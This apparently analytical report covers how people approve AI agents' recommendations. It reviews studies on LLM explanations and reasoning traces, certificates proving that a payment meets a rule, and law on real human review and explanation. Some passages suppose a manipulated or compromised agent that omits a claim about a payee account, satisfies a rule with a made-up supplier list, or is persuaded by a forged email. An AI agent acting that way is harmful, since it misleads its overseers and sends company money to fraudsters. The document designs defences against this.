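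In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The human checks on the agents' work covered only 30 papers per stage, but the pattern matches the 2024 one even though the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

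Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. They describe this comparison as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in several ways. The larger gains also may not mean that people judged the recommendations better, because if the AI is usually right, people who accept everything it explains will also show a gain.

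These averages don't justify removing the controller. They combine many measures of performance, few of which resemble the cost of one fraudulent wire among hundreds of good ones. People and AI working together also did better when they handled different parts of a task. An agent can match 40 invoices faster than any controller, but the controller can phone someone at the supplier who knows whether the account has changed.

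### Explanations written by language models

A language model can argue fluently for almost any answer, so its explanations might mislead people more than highlighted words do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation or were given clickable sources. The sources also increased reliance on right answers.

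In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested full chains of thought, which they call reasoning traces. They gave high school graduates problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, chosen to be too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

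| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The paper concludes that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures are more favourable to traces. People who read a full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they told the two apart as well as people who read arguments on both sides. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so a gap of less than roughly 14 points between two groups could easily be chance. Every difference in the column for wrong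 answers is smaller than that.

Arguments on both sides still look like the most promising format for an approver, because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often. They are also easy to produce, since a second model can write the case against a payment. But the advantage over a bare answer was only seven points, and people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

In Palod and colleagues' data, when people found a full trace unhelpful, they usually rejected the answer, and 67% of their judgements were correct. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgements were correct. A confused trace may therefore be a useful warning. Summaries, which most providers now return, were less useful as a warning, with 58% of judgements correct when people found them unhelpful. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM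 Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's traces as the hardest to follow and summaries of them as easier. Tidying a trace may make it easier to read but also remove some signs that the answer is wrong, though these samples are too small to confirm this.

The studies using language models differ less from the older ones than one might expect. One-sided arguments still make people more likely to agree. The newer studies mainly add that people can use contradictions as a warning and that links to sources help. Judging an answer as a whole is a fairly crude test of a long chain of reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) separately measures whether people can find the step where the reasoning goes wrong, which is closer to what a controller needs to know whom to ring.

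### The case for verifiability

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. In their account, so many experiments failed because most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which does not necessarily let the person verify it.

Their example is a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the AI, but it doesn't show whether the review is positive, and a reader who relies on it alone will be misled. Another AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia. That sentence is enough to confirm the answer, even if the AI already had the answer stored and looked up the sentence afterwards.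 For a single decision, whether an explanation reflects what influenced the AI matters less than whether it lets the person check the answer.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 cases. In 21 of those, people and AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone, and in the other three, the AI's advice was enough to beat the better of the two even without the explanation. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation did allow verification, people and AI together beat either alone. The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, and "allows verification" is loose enough that knowing the results could have influenced their sorting.

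Some evidence doesn't fit a strict version of the thesis. The highlighted words in the book reviews proved nothing about the answer, yet they were associated with better decisions when the AI was wrong. Palod and colleagues chose problems whose answers participants could not verify, and explanations still seemed to help a little. An explanation can also expose a bad reason without settling the answer. Fok and Weld accept this, giving the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They reply that such obvious errors are rare, because an AI often gives a credible reason for a wrong answer. A bad reason also doesn't prove the answer wrong, so the person then has to solve the problem from scratch.

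Some explanations also didn't help even though people could in principle check them, such as the written directions through the maze and the list of ingredients. The thesis is more convincing as a claim that an explanation helps when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task and the person has a reason to make that effort. An approver under time pressure can put less effort into checking, so the checks have to be short.

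How much an approver can verify from an explanation also depends on the question. A clear path to an exit proves that the maze has a way out, but to check that the exit is the nearest of three, a person would need the shortest path to each. Similarly, if an agent recommends the cheapest of three suppliers, the approver needs all three quotes to check the recommendation, not just the winning one.

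### Answers that come with proof

For some problems, a computer program can supply evidence that settles the answer. For example, a company may have to divide its finance staff between an early and a late shift, when certain pairs of people may not work the same shift. This can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each person and a line between each such pair. The division is possible exactly when the graph is bipartite, meaning that its points can be split into two groups with every line running from one group to the other.

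If the answer is yes, the program returns a two-colouring, with each point marked red or blue. A person can check it by confirming that every line joins a red point to a blue one. If the answer is no, the program returns an odd cycle, which is a closed chain with an odd number of lines. The shortest has three, such as Ana–Ben, Ben–Carla and Carla–Ana. If Ana works early, Ben has to work late, so Carla has to work early and clashes with Ana. The same thing happens in any odd cycle, because the shifts alternate along the chain and the last person ends up on the same shift as the first.

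Every graph has either a two-colouring or an odd cycle, but never both, so the program can always prove its answer. Computer scientists call such a program a certifying algorithm and its evidence a certificate. For an input $x$, it returns an answer $y$ and a certificate $w$, and a simple checker accepts $(x, y, w)$ only if $y$ is the correct answer for $x$. The person checking doesn't have to trust the program or know how it works. A valid colouring is just as good if the program found it by luck or has a bug that spoils other answers.

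The certificate covers only the constraints that were entered. If the manager forgot to list that two people must not work together, a correct colouring can still put them on the same shift.

For some questions, the evidence for one answer is easier to check than the evidence for the other. With three shifts instead of two, a valid timetable is still easy to check, but no known kind of proof is always short when no valid timetable exists. Similarly, one entry in the payment register proves that the company has already paid an invoice, but to show that it has not paid, somebody has to search the whole register and know that it is complete.

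### Certificates of validity for agents

Gabbay's June 2026 proposal would extend this idea to payments by having an agent prove that its action satisfies a formal rule. The proof comes in a certificate of validity, which also identifies the rule, the proposed action, the public data and the approved settings of the checking software. The payment system would reject a wire transfer if its certificate failed.

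To make the proof possible, a program called a compiler turns the rule into arithmetic, where zero means true and any positive number means false. It turns "$t$ equals $t'$" into $(t - t')^2$. "And" becomes addition, because two non-negative numbers add up to zero only if both are zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if either number is.

Suppose the rule for wires is that the payee's account $a$ must be one of two approved accounts, $p_1$ or $p_2$, and that the amount $m$ must equal the invoiced amount $v$. The rule holds exactly when

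$$(a - p_1)^2 (a - p_2)^2 + (m - v)^2 = 0$$

For example, if the approved account numbers are 4 and 7, paying the invoiced amount to account 7 gives $3^2 \times 0^2 + 0 = 0$, so the payment satisfies the rule. Paying it to account 5 gives $1^2 \times 2^2 + 0 = 4$, so that payment does not.

If the certificate uses a zero-knowledge proof, the payment system doesn't need to see all the numbers. A bank could then confirm that a payee is on a company's supplier list without seeing the list. The public data would have to include something like a hash of the real list, or a compromised agent could satisfy the rule with a made-up list. Unlike a proof of inference, which concerns the model's computation, this proof concerns the action, so it works equally well whichever model proposed the payment.

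A failed check doesn't show that the action breaks the rule. Gabbay gives the example of a table that records 2² = 4 but lacks the earlier step it depends on, 2¹ = 2. The claim is true, but the check rejects the table because the evidence is incomplete.

Even with a valid certificate, the rule may be the wrong one, and Gabbay adds that the compiler may have bugs. The scheme is still a proposal, and he leaves measuring its overhead to future work.

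Unlike a two-colouring, which anyone can check by eye, a certificate of this kind relies on a cryptographic proof that only software can check. The controller therefore sees a message such as "Payee approved: verified", and might take it to mean that someone has confirmed the account with the supplier. But the rule may require only that the account is on the list, and a clerk may have added it that morning because of the same email that persuaded the agent. The controller would then have misunderstood a valid proof. It would help to show the rule in plain words next to the result, along with when the list last changed and on what evidence.

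### The wire as a list of claims

The agent's note in Schrock's sample gives the controller nothing to check about the debt. The version below, which uses invented details, gives the controller something to check. The agent proposes to pay $2,400,000 for invoice 118 to an account that the company has never used.

| Claim | Source | How to check it | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company owes $2,400,000 | Contract, clause 7; invoice 118 | Compare amounts and terms | Amounts match |
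| The goods arrived and passed inspection | Delivery record; inspection report | Open both | Goods arrived; no inspection report |
| The company has not paid already | Complete payment register | Search by invoice number and amount | No earlier payment |
| The new account belongs to the supplier | Email of 4 June only | Ring the number on file from before 4 June | Not confirmed |
| The payment follows the wire policy | Policy text; certificate of validity | Software checks the proof | Follows it if both approvers sign |

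The controller can read this list in about a minute and see that two of the five claims lack support, which the original note did not show. The list also serves as a case against the payment, the format that best limited wrong acceptances in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

The company should decide in advance which claims every wire must include. If the agent chose them, a manipulated agent could leave out the claim about the account. For the same reason, the approval software should fetch the contract and the register itself rather than rely on the agent's copies.

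A link to a source is useful only if the source would probably look different if the claim were false. The email of 4 June fails this test because a forger would have written the same email. A controller who opens it confirms that somebody sent it but learns nothing about who owns the account. A call to a number the company had before the email arrived is much better evidence, since the real supplier would say so if it had not changed banks.

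The list doesn't show why the agent proposed the payment. An engineer investigating the agent would want to know that, but the controller can decide on this payment without knowing.

The experiments used mazes, meals and exam questions, not corporate payments, so they support this layout only indirectly. A company could test it by giving some approvers the original note and others the list, with the same planted errors in both queues. The test should include some payments where every document is in order but the account is wrong, because a list with four good entries might make approvers careless about the fifth.

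Even if the controller confirms every claim, some of the decision remains a matter of judgment. Fok and Weld draw on psychology research that separates problems with a demonstrably correct answer from those that call for an evaluation. Whether invoice 118 matches the contract has a demonstrably correct answer. Whether one phone call is enough confirmation for $2,400,000, or the company should also ask the bank, depends on how much risk it will accept. Suppose the inspection is a week late and the supplier says it can't pay its staff until the money arrives. The contract allows the company to wait. Paying early might save a supplier it needs, but the company could lose the money if the goods are faulty. The agent can set out the likely costs of each choice, but no document settles which risk to take, and two sensible controllers could decide differently.

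## What the law counts as a human decision and as an explanation

When two sensible controllers could decide differently, it matters which person decides, and the law sometimes requires that a person decide. This raises the legal questions of when a person's approval makes the decision theirs, and what a company or public body must tell someone who asks why it decided against them. An insurer can satisfy the law on one question but not the other, for example if its doctor studies a claim for an hour but sends a one-line refusal, or signs a well-explained refusal without reading it.

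Most of the rules on these questions protect individuals who deal with public bodies, lenders or insurers. A company paying a supplier owes far less explanation to anyone, so loans and insurance claims are better test cases than the wire transfer.

### The one who decides must hear

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order that cut the maximum fees livestock agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The law let him do this only after a "full hearing". An examiner had taken the evidence, and an acting secretary had listened to the lawyers' arguments. The Secretary stated in the order that he had carefully considered the whole record. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, and that everything he knew about the case came from talking to his staff.

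*Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned an allegation that the man who took responsibility for an order had heard none of the arguments, although another man, who took no responsibility for it, had heard them. A lower court struck out the allegation, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling and said that "the one who decides must hear". To hear, in this sense, is to consider the evidence and the arguments, which can be on paper. The Court reasoned that judges accept an official's findings of fact because they assume that the official weighed the evidence.

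The Court refused to treat the statement about careful consideration as conclusive, because an official could then meet the requirement just by claiming to have met it. A digital signature on the statement would prove who made it, but not that it was true.

However, the Court allowed assistants to investigate and to sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the official then considers and appraises the evidence that justifies the decision. By analogy, an approver could let an AI agent sort through 40 documents. An approver who sees only the agent's conclusion is closer to the Secretary in the allegation. Most approvers see a summary, which puts them somewhere in between. In that opinion, the Court didn't say how little detail a summary can contain before the official is no longer appraising evidence.

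The Court required the government to answer the allegation that the Secretary had skipped the evidence, but it did not find that the allegation was true. It was also interpreting a statute that required a hearing, and it distinguished this duty from ordinary executive work.

### Why courts rarely question the official

The dispute reached the Supreme Court three more times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938) the Court held the order void because the Secretary had not given the agencies the full hearing. In 1939 the Secretary issued a new order setting fees for the disputed years. At the trial over that order, the agencies' lawyers questioned him in person about whom he had consulted and how he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits.

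His answers showed that he had handled the record much as judges do. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that nobody should have questioned him about it. The Court said that such questioning of a judge would destroy judicial responsibility, and that an official who decides in a similar manner deserves the same respect. It assumed such officials to be "men of conscience and intellectual discipline".

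Under the two rulings, the official has a duty to consider the evidence, but a person who suspects a breach usually can't ask the official about it. Courts tend to presume that a signed decision was made properly unless the challenger has evidence from another source.

Approval software can supply such evidence. It can record when an official opened a request, which documents they viewed and when they signed. If the log showed 1.2 seconds per case, as Cigna's internal documents did, a challenger could make the argument without asking anyone what they were thinking. A government lawyer might reply that using the log is just another way of probing the official's mind. That objection seems weaker than it was in 1941, because a log records conduct. It would be hard, though, to tell from a log whether someone had read the file on paper.

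### A token reviewer under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that no person makes. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

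There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still put their case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

Because of the word "solely", companies could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement.

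A loan officer who isn't allowed to overrule the system therefore fails the test, no matter what the officer signs. An officer who can overrule it but almost never does is harder to judge, because a careful officer would also rarely overrule a very good system. The company would need other evidence, such as whether the officer catches planted errors.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its methods in general terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights because it considered them trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

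In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the case said that a bank almost always refuses a loan when it receives a low credit score. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the bank decides whether to lend.

Its main argument was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. Any firm could then avoid the article by splitting the work between two companies.

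The ruling doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it, since the German court had already described the lenders' reliance. It also leaves open what happens when a bank runs its own AI agent and its own employee approves the refusals. The ruling's argument about the gap depends on one company producing the score and another using it. In the in-house case, the bank has all the information, so the question is again whether the employee's involvement is real. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* predicts effects beyond banking, and the reasoning would apply about as well to an outside firm that sells fraud scores to insurers as to SCHUFA.

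Whether an approver "draws strongly" on a score is a causal question about the approver. A refusal rate is only a rough guide, because an officer who ignored the score might have refused many of the same people for other reasons. A bank could test this by giving its loan officers the same 100 files with different scores attached. If they refuse 10 applicants when the scores are good and 95 when the scores are bad, they draw strongly on the score. If refusals rise only from 10 to 20, the rest of the file matters more. The officers' signatures would be valid in both cases, so they don't show how strongly the officers drew on the score.

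### Claim denials in Arizona

Arizona has one of the plainest rules on what an approver must do. Under Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, a health insurer may not deny a claim as medically unnecessary until its medical director has individually reviewed the denial. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" in each review and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The same applies when the insurer refuses to approve a treatment in advance.

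The statute never mentions AI, although the Arizona Medical Association, which proposed the bill, presents it in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) as a safeguard against AI. An earlier House version would have banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, but the legislature dropped that wording. The final wording is broader in one way, because "any other source" also covers a nurse's note or a matching program like the one at Cigna. It is also weaker, because an AI system may still recommend the denial as long as the director doesn't rely on it alone.

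"Individually" would seem to rule out signing 50 denials with one click. The other two requirements are harder to apply. The statute doesn't define independent judgment or set a minimum time. A director who confirms that the patient's name is correct has technically relied on something besides the recommendation, but has hardly exercised medical judgment. Approvals need no review, so the statute requires a person only where a mistake would hurt the patient. Wire transfers are different because the harm usually comes from approving them.

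The bill passed by Arizona's legislature required the medical director to sign and explain each written refusal of advance approval, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of *HB 2175*. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, which summarises a bulletin from the state's insurance regulator, reports that another law removed the signature requirement from 26 September 2025. Insurers must still give specific reasons and keep an internal record of the director responsible. Within a year, Arizona had begun to require the director's judgment and dropped the signature requirement. This may be a coincidence of two separate bills, but it is sensible to put judgment first.

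### What a refused customer can ask for

The leading European case on explanations began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her credit as too poor in an automated check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions like this. The company gave CK a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but CK received nothing more, and another court had to work out what the company had to tell her.

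That court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to hand over the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over a year, to let her check this information.

A check was justified because the information CK had received, including the score, indicated that her credit was very good, while the assessment that led to the refusal had found the opposite.

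The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough, because an ordinary person can't use either to see what happened. A bare result is also inadequate, because the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, and CK could not contest a score without knowing which of her data affected it and how.

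The Court suggested a shorter explanation than the expert's list. It could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The lender might tell the invented loan applicant, who had 40 of the required 50 points, "We would have approved the loan without the missed payment, or if you had been using half as much of your credit limit." The applicant can understand that without seeing the points table, and can act on it if the missed payment belongs to someone else.

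For language models, the words "actually applied" appear to require a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not describe the one applied to CK. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the real assessment, including why that differed from the score she had received. A bank that sent customers its agent's stated reasoning would risk omitting what had caused the refusal. Rerunning the agent with changed data would be a safer basis for the explanation, though not a perfect one.

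Companies can't refuse to give an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. If Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal one, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much CK may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty, which applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its specific principal reasons, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. These duties are in the regulation itself, so they would still apply if regulators withdrew any separate guidance on algorithms.

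For a scoring system, the regulation's official commentary allows more than one way to choose the reasons. One is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant. For the applicant with 40 points, the two largest shortfalls were time in the job and credit use. A letter that gave only those two reasons would be accurate, but it would leave out the missed payment, which alone was enough to change the result. The applicant would learn more from the kind of statement the CJEU suggested, but would not learn from it that two years in a job counts as short.

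### Logs, oversight and explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not systems that propose payments to suppliers. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to approval.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. (For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.)

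Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim. The experiments on overreliance give little reason to think that approvers who know about the bias are free of it, and a company could train its staff to recognize it and still give them 20 seconds per case.

Article 86 applies to decisions based on the output of most of the listed high-risk systems. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation, which must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to decisions made solely by automated means, so a bank can't avoid it by showing that a loan officer actually made the decision.

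The first two duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date.

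It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay to most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 12 and 14 but not Article 86. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the 2027 date for the obligations on listed high-risk systems without distinguishing between chapters. A customer who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could expect a dispute over whether any system yet counts as high-risk for that purpose.

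### The customer's explanation and the approver's

Nearly all these duties to explain are owed to the affected person, usually after the decision. The approver needs different information, and needs it before deciding. A loan applicant already knows whether they missed a payment, so it helps them to learn that the missed payment was decisive, but the loan officer needs to know whether the applicant missed it.

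Of these rules, only Article 14 directly addresses what the approver can know about the system. It covers understanding the system in general and doesn't entitle a loan officer to the reasons for each recommendation. An officer who works with an outside company's score may be worse informed than the customer, because the GDPR gives the customer a right to have a court examine information withheld as a trade secret, while the officer has only what the bank negotiated in its contract.

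The two legal questions also affect each other. Suppose an insurer's agent recommends denying a claim for a blood test because the patient's records show no earlier deficiency. The medical director finds that reason unconvincing but denies the claim because the patient had the same test a week before. The director made the decision, so the letter to the patient should give the director's reason. If the insurer's software copies the agent's text into the letter, the patient will contest the wrong point. If the director had signed without reading, the agent's reason would be the accurate one to send, but the insurer would have broken the rule on individual review.

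### What a signed receipt would prove

A company subject to any of these rules might produce a signed receipt showing that a named person approved a stated decision at a stated time. The table covers the case where the receipt is genuine and passes every check.

| Rule | Would the receipt satisfy it? | What the receipt could help prove |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan*: the official considers the evidence | No | Who took responsibility, and when |
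| GDPR Article 22: a person has real influence | No | That a person with authority took part |
| SCHUFA: whether the lender draws strongly on the score | No | Little alone; many receipts compared with scores would show how often the two agree |
| Arizona: individual review and independent judgment | No | That the director handled each denial separately |
| GDPR Article 15: explain the procedure actually applied | No; it contains no explanation | Which decision the explanation has to cover |
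| Regulation B: specific principal reasons | No | When the lender decided |
| AI Act Article 12: automatic logs | Only in part, since the system must also record its own operation | That nobody has altered the record of the approval |
| AI Act Article 14: effective oversight | No | That people do override the system, if refusals are signed too |
| AI Act Article 86: explain the system's role and the decision | No | That a person approved after the system's recommendation |

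A valid signature can meet most of the requirements of rules about signatures themselves, such as eIDAS or the drug regulator's rule on electronic records, because those rules are about who signed and what the signature means.

A receipt can also help whoever challenges the decision. Fifty denials signed in the same ten seconds would be strong evidence that an Arizona medical director did not review them individually, and the insurer could hardly dispute the times on its own signed records. If Dun & Bradstreet had signed the information it sent to CK, the signature would have been valid even though the information described her credit as very good when the real assessment had found it too poor for a €10 contract. But the signature would have let her prove exactly what the company had told her.
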